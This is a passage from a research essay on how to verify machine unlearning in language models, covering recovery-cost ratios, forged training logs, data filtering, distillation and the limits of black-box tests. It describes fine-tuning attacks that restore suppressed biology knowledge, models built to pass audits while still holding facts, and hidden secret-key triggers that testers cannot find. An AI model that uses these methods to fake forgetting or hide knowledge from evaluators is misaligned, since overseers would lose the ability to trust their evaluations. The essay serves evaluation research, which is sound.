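Later work points to the same conclusion. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text, and found that the models lost pre-trained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. The paper gives a mathematical reason for this. If a model learned a fact in fine-tuning, an earlier version of the model lacks that fact but has all the other original knowledge, so unlearning only has to return the model to something like that version. No such version exists for a fact learned in pre-training, and the paper proves, under certain assumptions, that removing such a fact must also remove some of the model's other knowledge.

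### Recovery cost as a ratio

Deeb and Roger fix the attack and measure how much knowledge it recovers. Researchers have also long set a target for recovery and counted the steps or seconds that an unlearned model needs to relearn that much of its forget set. Deeb and Roger object that such a count has no reliable baseline. A model might relearn something in 50 steps because it still had the knowledge or because the knowledge is easy to learn.

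A never-trained reference can provide the baseline. *Anamnesis Index*, a score that researchers introduced for image classifiers, already uses one. As *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024) sets out, it divides the unlearned model's relearning time by that of a model trained from scratch without the data. A more general definition can combine this ratio with Deeb and Roger's held-out facts and the limited observer of Xu and colleagues. Let *C*(*M*) be the least cost at which someone can bring model *M* to a chosen accuracy on the forget set. Then

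recovery-cost ratio = *C*(unlearned model) / *C*(never-trained reference).

The number means nothing until the evaluator states several conditions:

- the access that the person has, such as prompts only, a fine-tuning service or the weights;
- the data they may use, and in particular whether it includes the facts being tested;
- the accuracy that counts as recovery;
- the budget, in steps, tokens or money, at which the evaluator stops trying.

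Suppose the forget set consists of facts about Halvick and other invented authors. An attacker has the weights and the whole forget set, and can train for up to 10,000 steps. Recovery means reaching 80% accuracy. The rebounding model recovers in 50 steps and the untaught model reaches 80% in 5,000, so the ratio is 50/5,000 = 0.01, and starting from the rebounding model takes only 1% of the work. If the resistant model needs 4,800 steps, its ratio is 0.96, and starting from it saves almost no work. A method that removed some of the knowledge might leave a model that needs 2,000 steps, with a ratio of 0.4.

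In this version the attacker trains the model on the same facts that the evaluator asks about, so some of the recovery is ordinary learning, and people disagree about how much a fast recovery then proves. Now suppose the attacker has only facts about the authors' prizes, and the evaluator asks only about birthplaces. The rebounding model might again take 50 steps. The untaught model will never learn the birthplaces, because facts about prizes don't reveal them. The evaluator can report only that the untaught model hadn't succeeded after 10,000 steps and that the ratio is below 50/10,000, or 0.005. When the held-out facts are independent of the training facts, the ratio can't distinguish degrees of difficulty very well, but it gives much clearer evidence that the knowledge came from the weights.

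Recovery can take little training even when the ratio is high. If the facts were so simple that the untaught model learned them in 60 steps, an unlearned model that needed 50 would have a ratio of 0.83. Unlearning would have removed most of the head start, yet anyone with the data could restore the knowledge in those 50 steps. A developer deciding whether to publish a model that once contained dangerous knowledge needs both the ratio, which shows how much of the original training survives, and the number of steps, which shows how much work an attacker would have to do.

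### A measured ratio

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for a real example, though not as a ratio. Shilov and colleagues trained small language models, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and tried to produce models that knew no biology. Two of the models approximated a reference that had never been trained on biology. For one, they left out articles that an automatic classifier had labelled as biology, and for the other they also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. They trained a third model on everything and then applied RMU to it.

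They also tested their own method, SGTM, which reserves a small part of the network for biology. During training, articles labelled as biology can change only that part, and the developer sets its weights to zero at the end.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps each model needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The last column compares each count with the count for the model trained without biology articles.

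| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.15 |
| Trained without biology | 325 | 85 million | 1.00 |
| Trained without biology or related subjects | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or about 137 million. The model trained without biology therefore needed roughly 60% as much biology text as the original was trained on, while the RMU model needed about 10%. RMU removed something, since recovery wasn't instant, but the RMU model kept most of its advantage over the model trained without biology.

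SGTM produced something like the resistant model. Its training included biology articles, yet relearning the subject took as much training as it did for models that Shilov and colleagues had trained without those articles. The knowledge is therefore close to absent if judged by recovery cost, even though it would count as present if judged by training history. But SGTM also made the model slightly worse on general topics, which could slow any kind of learning. The filtered models are also imperfect references, because articles on other subjects can contain some biology. And how well a small model predicts Wikipedia may be a poor guide to what a large one could help someone do.

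### Measuring the whole relearning curve

A count of steps to a target ignores what happens on the way. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that takes in the whole course of relearning. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and track how far its error is above the lowest level that training can reach. *Relearning convergence delay* is the total of this excess over time:

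RCD = ∫₀^∞ [error after training for time *t* − lowest achievable error] d*t*.

In practice, the sum covers only the first *K* steps of relearning, adding the excess error (the amount above the minimum) at each one. Suppose two models both start with an excess of 2. In the first, the excess halves at every step, and the total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. In the second, it falls by a tenth at every step, and the total is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. The two models make equally large errors before relearning begins, but the second relearns much more slowly.

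Tran and Woo prove that, for convex problems and a particular form of gradient descent, the delay can't exceed the initial excess error multiplied by the *condition number*, which describes how unevenly the error surface curves in different directions. Training is slow when the surface is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. Raising the error on the forget set or making the surface harder to descend could therefore increase the delay. Only the first affects the model's outputs before retraining. The proof doesn't cover large neural networks.

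The delay has no natural threshold for successful removal. Tran and Woo treat a higher value as better, but a reference model that never trained on the forget set also has a finite delay, and a model that lacks the knowledge need not relearn it more slowly than that. Dividing by the reference model's delay would solve this and give a version of the recovery-cost ratio that depends on the whole curve. Without a reference, a developer might be tempted to train a model to resist retraining, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

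The result also depends on how one retrains the model. Tran and Woo tested image classifiers with three step sizes and found that the ranking of unlearning methods stayed mostly the same. Their own method, which adds random noise to the weights and raises the error on the forget set, scored well. They then used it to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and retrained the models with Adam, a different training algorithm. This time, adding both parts of their method to two existing ones reduced the delay, from 538 to 517 in one case and from 530 to 507 in the other. Both the type of model and the algorithm had changed, so one can't be sure which was responsible. Either way, an evaluator who tries only one way of retraining may badly misjudge how hard recovery is for an attacker who can choose among several.

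### Why recovery cost is a good standard

The main argument for this standard is that it describes what people who hold the weights can do. The ratio shows how much of an attacker's work the developer's original training has already done.

An attacker who can retrain a model on the forget set must already have the knowledge, which is a good reason to prefer held-out facts when the concern is misuse. A realistic attacker might own several textbooks on pathogens but lack one crucial step. Deeb and Roger's test measures whether retraining the model on the material such a person has would recover the missing step.

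The standard can also cover closed models if recovery cost is measured in prompts. Someone who judges by recovery cost can agree that customers who can only ask the rebounding model questions can't get Halvick's birthplace from it. They would insist only that the developer say which kind of customer the claim is about.

Recovery cost also comes in degrees, which correspond to what an attacker has to spend. Forget quality, the TOFU score, varies between 0 and 1, but it depends partly on how many questions the evaluator asks. Cryptographers have judged security by an attacker's resources for decades. As Xu and colleagues explain, secrecy is essentially impossible against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so cryptographers ask what an opponent with limited power can do. A developer could similarly promise that nobody with the weights and a given set of textbooks can recover the knowledge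 for less than a stated sum.

The third advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to find the right question. Deeb and Roger point out that nobody can try every possible prompt, and that RMU withstood many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten prompts. Fine-tuning replaces much of this search. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to answer, and the evaluator can then ask about the held-out facts plainly. The format still matters somewhat. Deeb and Roger tried several and recovered the most knowledge when they trained the model on the question, the letter of the right option and the answer together.

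Held-out facts also reduce the need for a reference model that was never trained on the removed knowledge. If the facts are truly independent, a model that lacks them should score about 25% on four-option questions, however much it has trained on the others, so the evaluator can compare scores with that known floor. The computation is also modest, at least for a model of this size. Deeb and Roger's main search used twelve short training runs for each unlearned model (six learning rates on each of two splits), although that is still much more work than asking the questions once.

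However, independent facts are hard to find, and some knowledge doesn't consist of separate facts. Nobody can divide the ability to write code into two halves so that practising one teaches nothing about the other. For such skills, an evaluator has to use the ratio instead, which requires a reference.

Deeb and Roger also accept that safety may not require removal, since a model could in principle contain dangerous knowledge that nobody can get at. They prefer to aim for removal because people have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist clever prompts.

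The definition depends on the lowest cost of recovery, but an evaluator can only measure the cost of the attacks they have tried. If they recover independent held-out facts in 50 steps, they have shown that the knowledge was in the weights and that 50 steps are enough to recover it. If they fail after 10,000 steps, someone else may still know an easier way, such as a password the developer built into the model.

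## The case for judging removal by how the model was trained

A developer who has built a password into a model knows it's there, even if no test reveals it. Some researchers conclude that inspecting a finished model can never show whether it has unlearned something, and that a claim of unlearning must rest on how the developer produced the weights.

### One set of weights, two possible histories

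Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, start from the way networks train. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the change in weights that would reduce the error, and applies the average:

*w*(next) = *w* − *η* · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g_b*) / *b*,

where *w* is the weights, *b* is the number of examples in the batch, *g*₁ to *g_b* are the gradients (the direction in which each example's error rises fastest) and *η* sets the size of the step.

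Each training step updates the weights using only the batch's average gradient, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a woman asks a company to delete her photo from the training data of an image classifier. For every batch that contained the photo, the company may be able to find another batch, without it, that would have changed the weights almost identically. Training without the photo could then have produced the weights the company already has. If unlearning requires only that, the company has unlearned the photo without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and the one used in the castle has to be returned, the builder can return the spare instead and leave the castle intact.

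They call the substitution *forging*, and prove that large batches make it easy. Let *σ*² be the variance of the update from a single example. Averaging over *b* examples divides the variance by *b*, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that a batch's update lies more than *ε* from the mean update is at most

*σ*² / (*b* · *ε*²).

Two batches that both lie within *ε* of the mean are within 2*ε* of each other, so either can replace the other. With *σ*² = 1 and *ε* = 0.1, the bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. As batches grow without limit, the probability that the company can forge a whole training run approaches 1. The strongest version of the theorem assumes the company can choose the batch size and collect new data indefinitely, which no real company can do.

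Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches that lacked a given image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights were about one millionth away from the originals. When they searched only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below one ten-thousandth. They conclude that unlearning is a property of an algorithm, and that the only claim a developer can offer for audit is that it ran a particular algorithm.

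This shows that we can't always tell from the weights whether one example was in the training data, but the weights may still contain evidence of a whole body of knowledge. The proof assumes that the replacement examples come from the same distribution as the originals, which is reasonable for one photo among thousands of similar ones. But if the forget set contains every text that gives Halvick's birthplace, the remaining texts probably don't include a batch that pushes the weights towards Valparaíso in the same way.

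Someone who judges removal by outputs or recovery cost can accept the argument and still ask why training history matters. Models with identical weights give identical answers and relearn at the same speed, whatever data they were trained on. The history matters to the woman who asked for her photo back, since she may object to the company's use of it even if another photo would have worked just as well, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know what an attacker could do with the model.

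### Forged records

Judging removal by training history requires a record of the training. An obvious candidate is a log of the weights at each step and the batch of data used to update them. A verifier repeats the steps and checks that the results match, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. Researchers designed such logs to prove who had trained a model, since a thief who has only the final weights would struggle to invent a whole training run. But Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to fake unlearning already has a genuine log and only needs to replace the batches that contain the deleted data.

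The known forgeries are less convincing than they first appeared. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the weights differ when someone honestly repeats a training step. They tested several kinds of network, including transformers, the kind used in language models. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences, so a verifier who allows only for ordinary rounding noise would catch them. Forging a step exactly seems much harder. In principle, infinitely many batches may give the same gradient, but few of them consist of valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. A log that passes verification is therefore good evidence against the known attacks, but not proof that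 the log is genuine.

Cryptography may eventually provide stronger records. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that they did a computation correctly without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and is designed to resist forging. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model, because gradients, the internal state of the training algorithm and random sampling all make the proof much larger. Even a perfect proof of the computation would not be enough. Thudi and colleagues note that a developer could first find forged batches and then compute with them correctly, so a verifier would also need evidence of where the data came from.

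These difficulties lead some researchers to stop judging removal by how the model was trained. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical criterion for outputs instead. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, say that evidence about the process is hard to obtain from ordinary services, and compare the internal activity of image classifiers before and after unlearning. Such tests can provide evidence about what a model has lost, but they can't give the woman with the photo the assurance she asked for about what the company did with it.

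### Models that never read the text

The practical argument for judging the removal of dangerous knowledge by training history is that models never trained on the relevant text are harder to attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological weapons.

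O'Brien and colleagues first filtered documents using a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. The strong version of the filter discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The weak version did the same in that stage, but in the last 50 billion tokens it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which restored some of them. Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

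The evaluators found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they tested the models in two ways meant to limit such shortcuts. The first test used only the 868 questions that other language models couldn't reliably guess from the options alone. In the second, the evaluators presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

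| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance on the second test but not on the first. They may have kept some knowledge, or learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their models could score about 50% on the original questions. So the experiment tested removing a fairly modest amount of knowledge from a fairly weak model.

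They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the removed papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training.

This attack trains the model on the subject of the test, so slow recovery mainly shows that the model had a lot to learn. O'Brien and colleagues ran another experiment that gives better evidence about what was already in the weights. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons, which could undo suppression but couldn't supply knowledge that a model never had. The circuit-breaking model quickly regained its knowledge, while the filtered models didn't improve.

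### Training a new network on an unlearned model's outputs

Filtering is of no use to a developer who has already trained the model and can't afford to start again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied a possible substitute. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. For each next word, the student tries to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

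KL = Σ *P*(teacher) · log [*P*(teacher) / *P*(student)],

where the sum runs over all possible words and each *P* is the probability that the model gives to the word. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Lee and colleagues trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model on the English alone, as a reference that had never been trained on Korean. They then used this reference as the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.

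Next, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the reference model. The results were the same when they replaced English with addition and subtraction, and Korean with multiplication and division.

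The first student is a real case of the rebounding model. The formula suggests why its Korean came back so quickly. Once the student's outputs match the teacher's, the divergence is zero and training stops changing the weights. A student that already knows Korean can match the teacher by suppressing it, leaving most of what it learned in place. A student with random weights has no Korean to suppress and can learn it only from the teacher's outputs, which convey very little of it if the teacher predicts Korean as badly as a model that never learned the language.

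Judging removal by how the model was trained links the output standard to the recovery standard. Matching outputs are weak evidence that knowledge is hard to recover if the student's weights once held it, but much stronger evidence if the weights started out random. An evaluator can't tell from the students' ordinary answers which one will relearn quickly, but can predict it from how the developer trained them.

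In practice, the developer has no model that was never trained on the knowledge to use as the teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual and arithmetic models, then distilled the unlearned models into new networks. The new networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and sometimes almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. But the protection depends on how well the teacher suppresses the knowledge. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and distilling it gave less protection.

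Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − *α*) · *w* + *α* · *β* · *N*,

where *w* is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, *β* sets the strength of the noise and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. More damage made relearning slower and repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about all of it.

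The results were weaker when the method was tested on a real pre-trained model, Gemma-2-2B, using WMDP's questions on biology and cyberattacks. The model relearned more slowly, but its score on MMLU fell by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. They also used *α* = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and keeps the weights' relative sizes the same. The experiment therefore didn't test a fresh network, and the evidence for fresh networks still comes from very small models.

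Distillation also creates a problem for the strict definition by training history. The teacher had once learned Korean, and the distillation text included Korean documents, so the strict definition counts the knowledge as present even in a student that relearns Korean no faster than a model trained only on English. For dangerous knowledge, a list of the documents the network processed seems less useful than a record of its starting weights and the outputs the developer trained it to produce.

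### Missed texts and inferred facts

A developer can keep perfect records and still be wrong about what the training data contained. Bengio and colleagues list filtering errors among the main difficulties, along with cost and damage to the quality of the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier mostly on scientific papers and worried that it would miss the same knowledge in lectures, news articles or exam questions, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms to make the training examples more varied. They regard better filters as an ordinary engineering problem, which seems right for the errors one can find. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and removing whole documents also loses good text.

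Training on permitted data may also restore part of what a filter removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They trained some of these models without viral proteins and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The largest filtered model's predictions for viral proteins initially had a correlation of 0.141 with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning on measurements from non-viral proteins raised this to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On another set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

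Such inferences are a serious objection to relying on training history for dangerous knowledge, though not for personal data. O'Brien and colleagues also gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, and the models then did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but not when attackers also fine-tuned the model.

### The price of relearning after filtering

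Knowledge can be inexpensive to add even to a model that was never trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text.

Maiwald and colleagues could also restore their own filtered models cheaply. Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins brought back almost all the lost performance, and cost $47–79 for the most expensive model, which had three billion parameters. That model needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation to recover as one with 150 million parameters, though it was only 20 times as large. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but they trained only one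 model of each kind at each size. They also found that larger models needed a larger fraction of their original training data to recover, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found for text models.

Data may be a bigger obstacle to recovery than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that producing the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. How much protection this gives depends on the subject. For example, most of the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their models are already public.

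## Whether a model that still knows can pass any finite set of questions

A developer who can't filter the training data or distil a new network has to change the existing model's weights, and can check the result by asking the model questions. The output standard covers every possible input, but nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts.

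### What a finite list of answers can prove

Suppose an evaluator has 400 questions about Sigrun Halvick and wants to know whether a model has lost her birthplace. The argument against relying on the list is short:

1. The evaluator sees the model's outputs for those 400 questions and no others.
2. In principle, someone could build a model that responds to each of the 400 exactly as the untaught model does, and uses what it knows about Halvick everywhere else.
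3. That model passes the test.
4. It still answers Valparaíso if someone asks in a way that isn't on the list, so passing doesn't prove that the fact is gone.

A longer list of questions doesn't help unless it includes every question that would get the model to reveal the fact. Recovery tests have the same problem, since an evaluator can't try every attack either.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, use a similar idea to study companies that might swap their model after an audit. Let *h* be the model the auditor questioned, *S* the set of questions, and *H* the set of models the company could have built. The answers narrow the possibilities to

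*H*(*h*, *S*) = {*h′* in *H* : *h′*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*},

which is the set of models that agree with *h* on everything the auditor asked. Applied to unlearning, a pass proves removal only if every model in this set lacks the fact.

That depends heavily on *H*. If the company could build only very simple models, such as classifiers that separate the data with a single straight line, a few answers would determine most of the others. Large neural networks can fit almost any pattern of answers, so one answer barely constrains the others. Godinot and colleagues tested common kinds of classifier and found that those with more capacity to fit arbitrary data were harder to audit reliably. An evaluator who knows how the developer works may be able to assume a smaller *H*. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "auditor prior" for the set of models that an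 auditor can reasonably expect.

So answers alone can't prove that the knowledge is gone, but a pass can still be good evidence that it is. The strength of that evidence depends largely on what the developer knew about the questions.

### Questions the developer knows in advance

Passing may be very weak evidence that knowledge was removed if the developer has seen the questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* points out that a company can manipulate an audit more easily when it knows all the questions before it has to answer any. Zhou and colleagues built image classifiers that gave the outputs expected after unlearning but still processed the images internally as before. These classifiers passed output-based tests in about 97% of trials.

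The problem can also arise without cheating. Many unlearning methods train the model on particular sentences, and an evaluator who reuses those sentences is checking the outputs the method adjusted. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured how much this matters.

They ran the experiment on nine open models from five families, each with fewer than two billion parameters, using five random seeds per model, which made 45 cases. In each case they trained the model further on text containing eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They then repeated the training without the four facts to forget, to get a reference model that had never been trained on them. They applied several unlearning methods at various strengths, which produced 820 unlearned models.

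A common way to score such a model is to compare its predictions with those of the reference on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung tested the high-scoring models with paraphrases that had appeared in neither the original training nor the unlearning, and found that the models still knew the supposedly forgotten facts. Their loss on these facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than on similar facts they had never learned, a difference that makes the right answer about 17 times as likely.

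Comparing models on familiar phrasings could also identify the wrong one as the best. Across 15 of Yang and Yeung's cases, the model closest to the reference on the trained phrasings was on average 5.17 nats away from it on the new paraphrases. When they retrained the reference on the same data, its losses on most facts usually moved by less than 1 nat, so ordinary variation in training can't explain a gap that large.

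Gradient ascent and other methods that adjust the loss on chosen sentences did worst on Yang and Yeung's paraphrase test, which rejected 77–87% of the models they produced. Methods that edit the weights more directly made the model forget a fact across different phrasings, but they did more damage to the facts it was supposed to keep.

The paraphrases were also a short, finite list of questions, yet they showed that most of these models still had the knowledge. This is a good reason to test with new questions, and it suggests that questions can detect a lot of incomplete unlearning when the developer hasn't trained the model on them.

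### Secret questions drawn at random

Now suppose the evaluator draws questions at random from a large collection and keeps them secret. Let *q* be the share of the collection that would reveal the fact. The chance that *m* random questions all miss is (1 − *q*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*qm*). To bring that chance down to *r*, it is enough to ask

*m* = ln(1/*r*) / *q*

questions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for a share of one in 1,000, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

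| Share of questions that reveal the fact | Questions needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Questions needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

By the same formula, if 400 random questions reveal nothing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of the questions in the collection would reveal the fact. This holds no matter how someone hid the fact, as long as they couldn't predict the questions and the evaluator recognises any revealing answer. If a revealing question brings out the fact only half the time, the evaluator needs about twice as many questions for the same result.

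The guarantee covers only the collection the questions came from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that meets very little snow in testing and then goes to someone who drives only in a snowy region. A change of language could cause the same problem, since Lizzo and Heck's Llama 3 appeared to have forgotten facts in English but not in Hindi script. If one in 10,000 questions in the collection is in Hindi script, an evaluator who draws 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of drawing none in Hindi script.

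Srivastava turns this into a limit on how well anyone can estimate the risk. Take two models that respond identically except to revealing questions, where one always gives the fact away and the other never does. Let *d* be the share of users' questions that are revealing. Whatever method an evaluator uses to estimate how often the model gives the fact away, its average error for at least one of the two models will be at least

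(*d* / 4) · (1 − *q*)^*m*.

For people who write only in Hindi script, *d* is 1. With the numbers above, the error is at least 0.23 on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). More English questions would hardly help, but a few dozen questions in Hindi script would.

A secret test also becomes less reliable if the developer can submit more than one model. A model that reveals the fact on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 random ones. If a developer makes 100 such models and submits them all, about five will pass by luck.

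### A sealed test on models that still hold the facts

To check their own test, Yang and Yeung set aside a group of phrasings and used them only once, on control models. They knew that some of these models still held the facts.

Their test, which they call a screen, compares each model with the base model, meaning the model before it learned any of the invented facts. For each fact, they compute

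Δ = (tested model's loss on the right answer) − (base model's loss on the right answer).

The screen computes Δ for the four forgotten facts and for 16 similar facts that no model has seen. If the tested model has lost the forgotten facts, Δ should be about the same for both groups. If Δ is significantly lower for the forgotten facts, they are still too easy for the model, and it fails the screen.

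| Control model | Holds the facts? | Passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the facts, no unlearning | Yes | 0 of 45 |
| Never-trained reference | No | 44 of 45 |
| Taught the facts, right answers made unlikely | Yes | 28 of 45 |
| Taught the facts, imitates the base model on forgotten subjects | Yes | 10 of 45 |

The screen worked almost perfectly on the first two models, so it can distinguish a model that plainly has the knowledge from one that plainly lacks it. It did much worse on the third, which kept everything it had learned and differed only in giving the right answers a low probability. A model fails the screen only if it makes the right answers too likely, so one that makes them far too unlikely can pass.

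Yang and Yeung therefore added further checks on outputs, including one that the loss on the forgotten facts was close to the reference's. These caught most of the remaining cases, but the suppressed model still passed every check in 12 of 45. In those 12, the suppression happened to make the right answers about as unlikely as they were under the reference. Yang and Yeung note that a relearning test would catch this model, because the model would relearn the facts immediately.

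The fourth model's outputs on forgotten subjects were identical to the base model's, but its outputs on everything else had drifted during training. The screen detected this mismatch in 35 of 45 cases.

The 12 passes out of 45 don't establish a general failure rate. Most came from two model families, Qwen and OLMo. Qwen's retrained references also varied the most, so the test had to accept a wider range of losses. Each case had only four forgotten facts, and a fixed amount of suppression would probably be less likely to match a reference across several hundred. On the other hand, the evaluators had a never-trained reference, which almost nobody has for a large commercial model, and the suppression wasn't tuned to beat the test.

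Passing the screen is also weak evidence that a model matches the reference. Yang and Yeung applied the screen to the 820 unlearned models with their ordinary held-out paraphrases, and 322 passed. Only 28% of those were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent, given how much retrained models normally differ. The rest may have retained too much knowledge or made the answers too unlikely, so Yang and Yeung require more than the screen before they certify a model.

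### Choosing questions as the test goes on

Human testers rarely pick questions at random. If a model says something odd about Halvick's childhood, a good tester will follow it up. Choosing questions this way might seem to avoid the need for millions of them.

Choosing each question in light of earlier answers hardly helps in the worst case. Srivastava considers a model whose revealing inputs are scattered by a random rule, so earlier answers don't help the tester decide where to look next. Each new question has the same chance *q* of revealing the fact, however the tester chooses it, so the chance that at least one of *m* questions succeeds is at most *m* · *q*. If one input in a million is revealing, 10,000 carefully chosen questions have at most a 1% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires at least 950,000 questions. The bound is useful only while *m* is below 1/*q*. For three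 million questions the bound is 3, which excludes nothing because a probability can't exceed 1, so it doesn't show that an adaptive tester needs as many questions as a random one.

Godinot and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They prove that if a company's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions does better than random sampling. Their theorem is about an auditor estimating how differently a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups of people. It doesn't cover language models directly, but it rests on the general principle that an answer can guide the choice of later questions only if it helps predict other answers.

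Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava proves that a model can have revealing inputs that a tester with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding, but that someone with a secret key can produce at will. The proof requires that the tester cannot run the model's hidden check separately, so it applies to someone who can only send inputs and read outputs.

Testers usually have more clues to guide them when they question a real model. If the model outputs a fact in Hindi script, an obvious next step is to try Urdu or Bengali. The handwritten prompts that broke RMU also suggest that people can find weaknesses that a mechanical search misses. Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive questions beat random ones outside the worst case, but they probably do for models produced by ordinary unlearning.

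### Imitating a model that never knew

Even an evaluator who could ask every possible question would face another limit. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes each agent, whether a model or its evaluator, by its *partition*, which groups together the inputs the agent can't tell apart. The agent therefore responds the same way to every input in a group.

Suppose worked solutions to a sum have either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 kinds. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups. The judge sends a model one solution after another and accepts any reply with the same final answer. A model that reads only final answers can pass, and one that also reads the reasoning can pass with identical replies, so the judge can't tell them apart. But a model that misreads 8 as 3 will fail, because it gives the same reply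 to both and the judge expects different ones.

The judge can establish by testing that a model draws a distinction, but can't establish that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. Mahran proves that a model can in principle reproduce the behaviour of any agent whose distinctions it also draws. The model works out which group the weaker agent would put the input in, then gives that agent's reply. If the imitation is exact, nobody who sees only behaviour can detect it, even if they adapt their questions, randomise them or continue for many rounds.

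In the Halvick example, the weaker agent is the untaught model. A model that has learned her birthplace could answer every question as the untaught model would, and then no number of questions would tell them apart.

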